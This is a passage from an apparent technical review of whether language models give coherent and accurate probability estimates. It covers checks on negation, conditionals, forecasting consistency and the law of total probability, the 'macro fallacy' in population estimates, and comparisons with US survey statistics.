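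The experimental evidence is also indirect. Zhu and Griffiths tested only models with further training for chat. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested base models and found that they did poorly on negation and consistency. For example, "alcohol" should be a likely completion of "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and an unlikely one when "not" is removed. Failures of this general kind therefore exist before instruction tuning. On some constraints, though, larger models did worse than smaller ones, the reverse of Zhu and Griffiths' trend. The tests also measured the plausibility of next words rather than the probability of events.

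A simpler effect of next-word training could be a preference for common numbers. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. If a model favours familiar percentages in the same way, its answers will often be inconsistent, even if it makes no hidden inference about θ.

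Newer models make much smaller errors. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of questions about the 2020 US presidential election that people had answered before the vote. Its probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state added up to within 0.004 percentage points of 100% on average, compared with 24.8 points for people. However, GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could have subtracted one candidate's figure from 100 to get the other's. It still gave "A and B" a higher probability than at least one of the two events in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people.

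Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, provide evidence against a literal sampling account of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. They asked it for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. The answers were incoherent, yet 95% were identical in all five repetitions. If the model had drawn eight new examples each time, as in the illustration above, its answers for an event with an even chance would have had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, nearly all the incoherence disappeared.

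### Negated, narrower and broader claims

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) used claims of uncertain truth instead of pairs of events. GPT-4o generated the claims, and Freedman and Toni kept 517 after removing near-duplicates and unsuitable ones. Each claim came with its negation, a more specific version that should be less likely than the original, and a more general version that should be more likely.

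They used some of the claims to choose a prompt, then tested six models on the other 400 and GPT-4o on 100 of those claims. The table gives violation rates when they asked directly for a probability and averaged five replies.

| Model | Claim and negation miss 100% by over 10 points | Specific version not less likely | General version not more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 40.5% | 27.5% |
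| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 41.0% | 25.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.5% | 45.2% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2% | 54.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2% | 38.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 37.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 34.0% | 26.0% |
| Average | 72.1% | 41.6% | 28.2% |

Asking the models to reason step by step changed the averages by about one point or less. With a looser tolerance of 15 points, the average violation rate for negation was still 64%.

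The last two columns probably overstate the incoherence, because ties count as violations. If a claim has a probability of 62% and its specific version 59%, a model that rounds to the nearest 5% gives 60% for both and fails. The prompt also told models they could give moderate probabilities when unsure, which makes ties more likely. The negation results don't have this problem, since two answers near 50% add up to about 100%. Gemma 7B did better on negation than any other open model but worst on the other two checks. A model that gave most claims a probability near 50% would show the same pattern.

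### A decision model and two readings of Qwen

How an answer is read also affects these checks. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to say what a medical abstract concludes. For each label, they asked the models whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

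Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. The average gap was 0.293 for Qwen's answer-token probabilities and 0.122 for its stated probabilities. Jev's answers varied slightly between repeats, but that would account for a gap of only about 0.013. Jev's gap was still smaller than the gap for Qwen's token probabilities when Li and colleagues kept only cases in which both models gave a label similar probabilities, and when they removed labels whose negation is a double negative.

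Qwen's token probabilities and stated probabilities erred in opposite directions. By token probability, it answered "no" to both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A general bias towards "no" fits this result better than a pull towards 50%, which would have raised the average probability of a single label above the 1/3 that coherence requires. The average was 0.24. Wagner and Abend's point about best replies doesn't explain the result either, because the best replies to a statement and its negation are opposites. When Qwen stated its probabilities, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in only 10. The stated probabilities took only eight different values, and 70% of them were 0.05 or 0.95.

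Jev's errors fit the human accounts better, though not completely. On average, its probabilities were 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for "one of the other two", as a pull towards 50% would predict. The same pull should have lowered its probabilities for "not this label", which means the same as "one of the other two", but those were 0.007 too high on average.

Li and colleagues tested one language model with reasoning turned off and used one wording for each type of question. The prompt contained all the information needed, so the results concern how the model judges a text rather than which statistics it has stored.

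### Do coherent models forecast better?

Correct probabilities are coherent, so more coherent models might also be more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested this with systems built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models. The systems forecast events that took place after the models' training data ended. Some questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and others were generated from news articles.

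The Brier score measured accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The measure of incoherence was the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The conditional check tests whether a forecaster's answers for P(A) and P(B | A) multiply to its answer for P(A and B). Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 40% chance of winning an election, and its tax bill a 50% chance of passing if it wins. The chance of both should be 20%. If the forecaster answers 35%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.029, well above the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure.

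The table shows how closely violations of each check correlated with the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent systems forecast worse. The third column, worked out from the rules, shows whether a system that always answered 50% would pass the check.

| Check | Rule | Always 50% passes | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
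| Two conditionals | the same rule with a third event | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Split "or" | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| "And" limits | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | equivalent questions get equal answers | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
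| "And" with "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total probability | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "Or" limits | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |

The conditional check did best on the forecasting sites, but its correlation of 0.92 comes from only 14 systems, some of which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.97. The news correlation of 0.71, from 12 systems, has an interval of about 0.23 to 0.91. The low correlations are just as uncertain, and some depend on how incoherence is measured. With a second measure, the correlation for the total-probability check, which splits a group and adds the parts back together, rose from 0.20 to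 0.77 on the forecasting sites but stayed near zero on news.

More capable models may simply be more coherent and better at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues therefore also tried to make GPT-4o mini more coherent by generating related questions and adjusting its answers to be consistent with each other. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy.

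This is compatible with a mathematical result that Zhu and Griffiths cite, that for any incoherent set of probabilities some coherent set is closer to the truth. The result applies to the set as a whole, so individual answers can still get worse. Suppose a model gives A 80% and not A 40%. The nearest coherent pair is 70% and 30%. If A happens, switching to that pair reduces the total squared error from 0.20 to 0.18, but the answer about A gets worse. Another approach is to look for coherent probabilities in the model's internal numbers instead of adjusting its answers.

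Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link between coherence and accuracy in 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied little, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, while incoherence varied by a factor of about 100. Some models had training data from after the dates of the stock returns, which may have affected their accuracy.

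### Passing without information

A system that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten forecasting checks. On news questions, scores on those seven checks have an average correlation of 0.03 with forecasting accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the other three. On questions from forecasting sites, the averages are 0.41 and 0.63. This may be because hedging towards 50% helps a system pass the seven checks but makes its forecasts less accurate when one outcome is much more likely. These results come from only a few systems, so this explanation is tentative.

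A system that always answers 50% fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, but one that always answers 100% passes, since 1 × 1 = 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen reasoning model how confident it was in its answers. Its stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, so it seemed to obey the product rule. They then measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer over 16 attempts. By this measure, on 31% of two-step questions, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step when given the first step's answer, although the whole question can't be easier.

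Training for coherence can also produce uninformative answers. When Dragonevskiy trained a model only to avoid bets that would lose whatever the outcome, half of the runs ended this way. Adding a term that rewarded calibration solved the problem.

Richardson and colleagues correct for chance by subtracting the score a model would get if it gave every statement 50%. This removes the credit for constant hedging, but it would also give no credit for answering 50% about a fair coin. The correction therefore works better for statements that are clearly true or false than for population frequencies.

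A system that treats all traits as unrelated is the hardest for these checks to catch. Suppose it estimates the rate of diabetes at 12% in every age group and multiplies the rates of two traits whenever a question combines them. If 20% of adults are under 30, it estimates that 2.4% of adults are under 30 and have diabetes, so it passes both the conditional and total-probability checks. Detecting this requires outside figures, or at least a pair of traits known to be related.

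## Checks that split a group and add the parts back together

Under the law of total probability, the rate for a whole population must equal the average of the rates for its parts, weighted by size. In the invented exercise example, the model answered directly that 65% of adults exercise weekly, but the weighted average of its answers for two age groups was 53.5%. Anyone can repeat this check with smaller groups. Where survey data exist, they also show which answer is closer to the truth.

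### Splitting a population by a tree

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) organises the check as a binary tree, with the whole population at the top. Each round of splitting divides every group in two, so d rounds produce 2^d groups. At every level, each person belongs to exactly one group.

The researchers describe each group to the model in words and ask for an estimate. They then multiply each estimate by the group's share of the population and add the results. If the estimates satisfy the law, the total should be the same at every level of the tree.

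To continue the exercise example, suppose someone asks the same model about women and men within each age group. It answers 55% for women under 40, 63% for men under 40, 44% for older women and 52% for older men. If each age group is half women and half men, the totals are:

| Level of the tree | Groups | Estimate for all adults |
|---|---|---|
| No split (direct answer) | 1 | 65% |
| Age | 2 | 53.5% |
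| Age and sex | 4 | 51.9% |

The tree also shows that nearly all of the conflict is between the model's answer for the whole group and its answers for the two age groups. The answers for women and men average 59% for the under-40s, compared with the model's direct answer of 60%, and 48% for older adults, compared with 50%.

Wolf and colleagues applied the procedure to several subject areas and frontier models and found widespread violations. They looked most closely at persona prompting, in which the prompt describes a kind of person and the model answers as that person would. In these tests, estimates rebuilt from finer groups were often closer to human data than the direct estimate for the population, a pattern they call the *macro fallacy*. The example would fit this pattern if a survey had found a figure near 50%.

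The pattern persisted when the structure of the tree or the estimation task changed, and a technique the paper calls implicit prompting recovered part of the effect. The paper concludes that models have relevant knowledge about subgroups but do not reliably use it when estimating totals.

Whatever its cause, the finding suggests that someone who wants a population figure may do better to ask about the subgroups and combine the answers. The conclusion about knowledge is harder to establish because it requires accurate subgroup answers, which an accurate total does not guarantee.

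### Other explanations for the macro fallacy

In both leading accounts of human incoherence, the same formula pulls every answer towards 50%, for example 0.1 + 0.8θ, where θ is the underlying probability. This pull can't make either the direct or the rebuilt answer better than the other, because it distorts both equally. In the exercise example, it would turn 60% and 50% into 58% and 50%, which average 52.8% with the same age weights. It would also turn the coherent total of 53.5% into 52.8%.

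Independent errors are a more serious alternative explanation. Suppose a model's answers have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, whatever the size of the group. The direct answer is then typically off by about 8 points. The error in an average over 16 equal groups has a standard deviation of only 8/√16, or 2 points, because overestimates for some groups offset underestimates for others. The rebuilt total would be much more accurate than the direct answer, even though the answer for each subgroup is not.

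*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example of such cancellation. The model's overall distribution matches the human one exactly, at 50–50, but its distribution for each subgroup is at a total variation distance of 0.6 from the true one. This would happen if two equally large groups said yes 80% and 20% of the time and the model swapped the two rates.

A fair comparison would therefore ask the model the direct question as many times as it is asked about subgroups. Repeating the same wording may not be enough, because GPT-OSS-120B, for example, usually gave the same answer when a question about stock returns was repeated. Sixteen rewordings of the direct question would be a better match for sixteen subgroup descriptions. If the average of those answers were as accurate as the rebuilt total, we could explain the total's accuracy without assuming that the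 model had useful knowledge about the subgroups.

Another test would split the population by something irrelevant, such as whether a person was born in an odd or an even month. Exercise rates hardly differ between those groups, so knowing the differences could not improve the total, but averaging still could. The macro fallacy persists across trees, but this doesn't show whether knowledge or averaging is responsible, because errors can cancel in any tree.

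A third explanation is that models that answer as a typical member of a group tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, as Wagner and Abend's argument predicts. Suppose four equally large groups say yes 70%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, which makes 47.5% overall. A model that always gives the majority answer puts the groups at 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, for a rebuilt total of 50%. If asked about the whole population directly, it puts yes at 0%, because the majority says no.

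In this example, the direct answer is off by 47.5 points and the rebuilt total by only 2.5, even though the four subgroup figures are each off by 20 to 40 points. To get this close, the model has to know which way each group leans, but that is much less than knowing the percentages.

The answer format therefore matters. Chen and colleagues found that described distributions did better than single answers on the World Values Survey. The same was true in their second survey domain, where the divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 with descriptions and 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers. Comparing direct and rebuilt estimates is most informative when the model describes a distribution at every level of the tree. If it gives single answers, splitting the population may mainly restore the spread that those answers lack.

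#### Where the weights come from

Rebuilding the total also requires the size of each subgroup. If the researcher takes the sizes from a census, the rebuilt answer includes outside information that the direct answer lacked. If the model supplies them, any advantage over the direct answer comes from the model alone, but errors in the sizes add to errors in the estimates.

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the group weights matter, using 2,088 opinion questions and human answers from 131 countries. Their method divides a country by age, sex and, where a model judges them relevant, education, religion and ethnicity. A model writes a persona and several viewpoints for each group, and a model answers the question from each viewpoint. They then averaged the answers within each group and combined the groups in different ways. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon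 distance from the human answers, where 0 means identical.

| Model | Direct answer for the country | Direct, told to consider several viewpoints | Rebuilt, population weights | Rebuilt, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.481 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.389 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.423 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

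The rebuilt answers were better for every model, by 11% to 36% with equal weights. Official population weights did slightly worse than equal weights, so outside information about group sizes can't explain this gain. Wu and colleagues also tried inverse weights, which give smaller groups slightly more influence, and got almost the same results as with equal weights. This adds little evidence, because they calculated each inverse weight from one minus the group's share, and those numbers are all close to one another when there are many small groups.

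These results cast doubt on the idea that the models know the subgroups well. Accurate subgroup figures combined with accurate weights give the correct total, so if the subgroup answers were accurate, the population weights should have done best. Wu and colleagues found that errors were larger for larger groups, which count for more under population weighting. Some of the error may also come from the weights, which were inexact because they multiplied separate national figures for each trait, as if education and religion were unrelated to age.

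The way Wu and colleagues read the answers could also have produced much of the gain. They used first-token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two options to the tenth power, so a model that leans 60–40 towards yes appears to give yes a probability of about 98%. A single direct answer read this way has almost no spread, but averaging over many groups and viewpoints can recover that spread. Wu and colleagues report that the contributions of the demographic groups and of the multiple viewpoints vary between their two sets of questions, so the demographic split accounts for only part of the gain.

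Finer splitting doesn't always help either. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared two ways of predicting how a demographic group answers political questions. Asking for the group's distribution generally worked better than simulating its members one by one, even though individuals are the finest possible split. The two methods differed in format as well as group size, so this result too may be about spread. Still, it suggests that the advantage of small groups depends on how the questioner obtains the answers.

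The macro fallacy is thus good evidence that direct answers often don't use everything the model could contribute, but weaker evidence that the model's subgroup knowledge is accurate. Testing that accuracy would require scoring the subgroup answers against the survey's own subgroup figures and, in particular, checking whether the model's differences between groups match the real ones. A model that gets the 10-point gap between younger and older exercisers right has learned something about age, even if both figures are too high.

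We also have no reason to assume that a direct answer should be a sum of the parts. A model may have learned a national figure from a press release and the subgroup figures from elsewhere, with nothing in training that forced the two to agree. If so, direct answers should be most accurate for totals that are published often, such as an unemployment rate, and least accurate for opinions whose national figures have rarely been published.

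### The same law with the evidence in the prompt

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the same law on questions that models can't answer from memory. The background is Scientist AI, a proposal from the AI safety organisation LawZero. It includes a predictor that can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. The two answers should agree, and LawZero's training method penalises inconsistency. Potash wanted to know whether current models give matching answers both ways without such training.

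Each item consists of a short set of invented records with an unstated fact behind them. In one, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the records show how often two of the sources have been right before. The unstated fact is whether a newspaper that reports no closure is careful. Calculated from the records, the probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

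0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for these five probabilities in separate calls, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Other items concerned faults in a machine, the effect of a charging method on batteries, and factual claims divided into smaller claims on which several sources had reported. The factual claims used invented names in place of the original ones. Some items stated every probability as a number, and others used only words such as "usually".

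#### The residual in log-odds

The measure of disagreement is the residual, but on a different scale from percentage points. If p is the direct answer and q the rebuilt one, it is

r = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)).

A positive residual means the direct answer is higher. In the exercise example, with 65% and 53.5%, the residual is 0.62 − 0.14 = 0.48. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On this scale, the difference between 1% and 2% counts as much as the difference between 33% and 50%. This is useful for rare events but can make tiny differences look large. Potash therefore treated answers below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%.

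A residual can arise because the model holds inconsistent judgments or because its answers shift with the wording. To separate these causes, Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings, including "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the residuals for one question are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, they average 0.5, and the inconsistency persists across wordings. If they are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, they average 0, and the disagreement is noise from the wording.

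A question's average residual over three wordings is rarely exactly 0, even for a perfectly consistent model, because the answers are noisy. The calculation therefore needs a correction. If σ² is the variance between wordings of the same question, noise alone gives this average a mean square of σ²/3. Potash squares each question's average residual, takes the mean over all questions, and subtracts σ²/3. The square root of the result is the *persistent residual*. GLM 5.3 has a σ of 0.53. Without the correction, a perfectly consistent model with the same noise would have a root-mean-square residual of about 0.31 and seem badly incoherent.

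| Model | Mean residual | The same gap in percentage points | Rewording noise (σ) | Persistent residual, with 95% interval | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
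| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

The mean residual averages absolute values over one wording of each of 90 questions. The persistent residual comes from 83 checks and gives large values more weight, so it can exceed the mean. The clearest case is DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has a median residual of only 0.013 but is consistently off on a few questions.

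GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 do not differ significantly in coherence, and both are significantly more coherent than the bottom three models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same mean residual, but averaging over wordings would remove most of GLM's disagreement and leave much of Gemini's. However, the intervals for their persistent residuals overlap considerably.

When the machine and source questions stated every number, no model's mean residual was above 0.055, so the models could evidently do the arithmetic. Verbal descriptions alone did not cause much trouble either, since six of the seven models had residuals of 0.11 or below when diagnosing machines from words. The largest residuals came from factual claims with several linked parts and sources described only in words, where Gemini reached 0.64 and Haiku 0.80.

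Those claims are true only if all their parts are, so a model that overestimates conjunctions should give direct answers higher than the rebuilt ones. Direct answers from Haiku and DeepSeek tended to be higher, but Gemini's tended to be lower. For most models, the errors varied between questions much more than they leaned in one direction, so no fixed correction would repair them.

#### Large residuals and large errors

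Every item has a correct answer, so Potash could also compare coherence with accuracy. Within each model, questions with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was 0.1 or less. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had only two and four residuals above 0.5, respectively, so their ratios are rough.

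Part of this correlation is arithmetic, as Potash points out, because direct and rebuilt answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. If their errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large, this effect alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37. Errors that both answers share would lower this figure, because they cancel in the residual, while larger errors in the direct answer than in the rebuilt one would raise it. Most of the observed correlations are well above 0.37, which suggests that the residual also tends to be larger on questions that are hard to answer by either method.

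This makes the residual useful when the truth is unknown, as it is for most questions people would want to ask. A large residual suggests that some of the answers are wrong, but a small one is weaker evidence that they are right, since both routes may share an error. For example, on the questions with verbal descriptions, a model could consistently take "usually" to mean 95% when the hidden figure was 75%, and its answers would be coherent but wrong.

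Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and DeepSeek, which used the most, came third. Because those models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning did not produce noticeably more or less coherent answers, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. Potash compared effort settings on the same prompts only to check that they changed the number of reasoning tokens. All seven models reasoned before answering, so the results don't show whether reasoning helps compared with none.

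Potash's study tests inference from numbers given in the prompt, so a model's score doesn't show whether it has learned accurate statistics about, for example, how many people exercise. Wolf and colleagues' questions depend on what the model has learned about real populations. Potash's results are relevant to those questions mainly because they show that current models can combine parts into a total when given the numbers. If models fail to do this for real populations, poor arithmetic is an unlikely reason.

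### When the rebuilt answer is better

The two studies also differ on which answer is better. Potash's test shows nothing like a general macro fallacy. The rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, and it reduced the average error for just three models, by at most 0.07 in log-odds.

The difference may come from the number of pieces and the difficulty of weighting them. Potash's questions have two or three possible states, which leaves little room for errors to cancel, while a population tree can have dozens of groups. The weights are also harder to get right in Potash's test, because the model has to infer from the evidence how likely each state is, while the shares of women and men in a country are much easier to know or look up. When DeepSeek's two answers were far apart, its errors in these weights averaged 1.06, compared with 0.63 for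 its probabilities given each state.

When the direct answer and the rebuilt answer were far apart, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. So a large residual doesn't necessarily mean that the parts are right and the total is wrong.

One battery question shows the failure that Wolf and colleagues describe. The records covered 300 batteries from two production lines, and the question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is the share among the batteries that had been charged slowly. That is too high because the older line's batteries made up most of that group and lasted better under slow charging. DeepSeek's separate answers about each line were all correct, and together they gave the correct figure of 60.5%. GLM made the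 same mistake about fast charging, answering 37.5% when its separate answers together gave the correct 27.5%. These were the only such mistakes in the battery questions.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found that splitting can help one system and harm another on the same questions. The test used nested labels for customer requests, such as "pay bill" within "banking". Joy compared a direct choice among all the specific labels with a choice rebuilt from probabilities for the broad categories and for the labels within each. The systems were Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters. On a set with 150 specific labels, rebuilding lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. It also lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on two other sets.

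Laya's gain seems to come from the format. Shuffling the options changed its direct choice in 62% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the set, but changed its rebuilt choice in only 26% to 42%. Shorter lists and averaging seem to have made its answers steadier, though Joy's design can't separate the effects of list length, instructions and order. Jev had more accuracy to lose, and some of its losses came from the category names. When asked about help with paying an electricity bill, it chose "pay bill" directly with a probability of 100%. But it favoured the broad category "utility" and gave zero probability to "banking", where the dataset files that request, so the rebuilt probability of the correct label was also zero. Descriptions of population groups can cause the same problem. If a model applies a different definition of "urban" from the census, its answers for urban and rural households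 may both be reasonable and still add up to the wrong total under census weights.

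## Comparisons with published population statistics

Coherent answers can still be wrong, so they also need to be compared with the true figures. Plečko and colleagues did this in November 2025 with ten US datasets on subjects such as health, work, money, drugs and politics.

Statistical theory gives a reason to doubt the 2024 claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that humanity had found a universal way to approximate distributions. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that when an unknown smooth function has d inputs, the error of even the best estimate shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of observations. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one input and 128 times as much with five.

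### Ten datasets and 169 tasks

A task pairs an outcome with one or more conditions, such as diabetes by age and income, and contains a question for every combination of conditions.

| Dataset | Subjects | Tasks with one condition | Tasks with two to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey | work, pay, education | 12 | 0 |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System | exercise, illness, disability | 9 | 39 |
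| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | alcohol, tobacco, drugs | 10 | 33 |
| Survey of Consumer Finances | food spending, homes, assets, debt | 15 | 11 |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | medical visits, costs, insurance | 10 | 11 |
| General Social Survey | political views, party | 10 | 0 |
| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) | weight, diabetes, alcohol | 4 | 0 |
| FBI arrest statistics | sex and race by crime | 2 | 0 |
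| Bureau of Labor Statistics | sex and race by occupation | 2 | 0 |
| Department of Education | sex by type of degree | 1 | 0 |

The 94 tasks with several conditions cover only eight outcomes, all of them yes-or-no: diabetes, high blood pressure, depression, health insurance, cigarettes, marijuana, cocaine and home ownership.

For tasks with one condition, the true figures are simple counts. For the other tasks, Plečko and colleagues used predictions from LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, and made them only for people left out of its training data. These predictions are also estimates, and any errors in them count against the language model.

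The sample prompts mention a person's traits but no country or year, so a model might reasonably answer for some other population. The year can matter. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports that US adults averaged 3.14 on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24 before the pandemic, and 3.97 in 2021–2023. But naming the year may not be enough. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), models given both a country and a year did better on differences between countries than on change over time.

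### How the score works

The distance between the model's probabilities P̃ and the true ones P is

D = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ |P(y | x) − P̃(y | x)|.

For each group x, this adds up the absolute differences over all the answers y, and then averages the groups by size. With a yes-or-no outcome, D is twice the average error, because an error on "yes" reappears on "no". The score is

S = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / D(baseline), 0).

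A score of 0 corresponds to a baseline that requires no knowledge of the groups. One candidate baseline gives every possible answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, a second candidate gives everyone 0% if the overall rate is 50% or less, and 100% otherwise. The candidate closer to the survey results is used. Plečko and colleagues say they give a score of 100 to any model whose answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey, but their published formula gives 100 only for an exact match.

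### Scores of models up to April 2025

These are the averages of the best open-weight models in a group that ran from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B:

| Format | One condition | Two to five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 | 17 |
| Probability ranges | 41 | 33 |

The multiple-choice scores are weak evidence about stored figures. Wagner and Abend's argument implies that a model that knows the rates may still put all its probability on the more likely answer. If every rate is below 50%, such a model answers "no" each time and scores 0, the same as the 0% baseline. Scores nearly doubled when models were asked for the probability itself.

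Scores did not clearly fall as the number of conditions rose. Models scored higher on tasks with one condition than on the rest, but those tasks cover different outcomes, and Plečko and colleagues found no steady decline from two conditions to five. Stone's theorem may be a poor guide here, since it concerns smooth functions of continuous inputs and most of these conditions have only a few categories. Instruction tuning made little difference overall. On the 94 harder tasks, each instruction-tuned model scored at least as well as its base model.

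OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both released in April 2025, were the strongest models tested, ahead of the open models. Plečko and colleagues ran them on 63 of the 94 tasks, using only probability ranges to limit the cost. Both still did poorly against the baseline that Plečko and colleagues stress most, which gives every group the true overall rate. This baseline would average 46 on the same tasks. If it were the zero point, they write, every model's score would be close to 0. They conclude that current models lack robust knowledge of real-world distributions.

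### A constant answer with the right average

The constant answer has an advantage that the models lack, because it comes from the reference data. It is also exact, while the models had to choose ranges five points wide. Take two groups of equal size with true rates of 10% and 20%:

| Answers | First group | Second group | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0% | 0% | 15 points | 0 |
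| A model | 17.5% | 27.5% | 7.5 points | 50 |
| True average for everyone | 15% | 15% | 5 points | 67 |
| Correct ranges | 12.5% | 22.5% | 2.5 points | 83 |

The model's estimates have exactly the right 10-point difference between the groups, but they still score lower than an answer that gives the groups the same rate. A score below 46 therefore can't show that a model lacks information about how rates vary between groups, because it may only have the overall level wrong.

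A fairer baseline would be the model's own estimate of the overall rate, repeated for every group. Even then, the distance formula could hide the model's knowledge. Suppose the model's overall estimate is 22.5%. Using that for both groups produces errors of 12.5 and 2.5 points, which average 7.5, so the baseline also scores 50. When all the answers are too high, the average absolute error depends only on how far they exceed the true rates on average. Squared errors would distinguish the two, averaging 56 for the model's own group answers and 81 for the baseline. Alternatively, subtracting the model's average error from the answers before scoring would give the model in the table a score of 100 and the baseline 67.

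The comparison is still useful in practice because it shows that, on these tasks, applying a correct national rate to everybody usually works about as well as asking a 2025 model for a tailored figure. For a person who wants to know their own chance of having diabetes, an error in the overall rate is as harmful as an error in the differences between groups.

### Levels and differences in newer models

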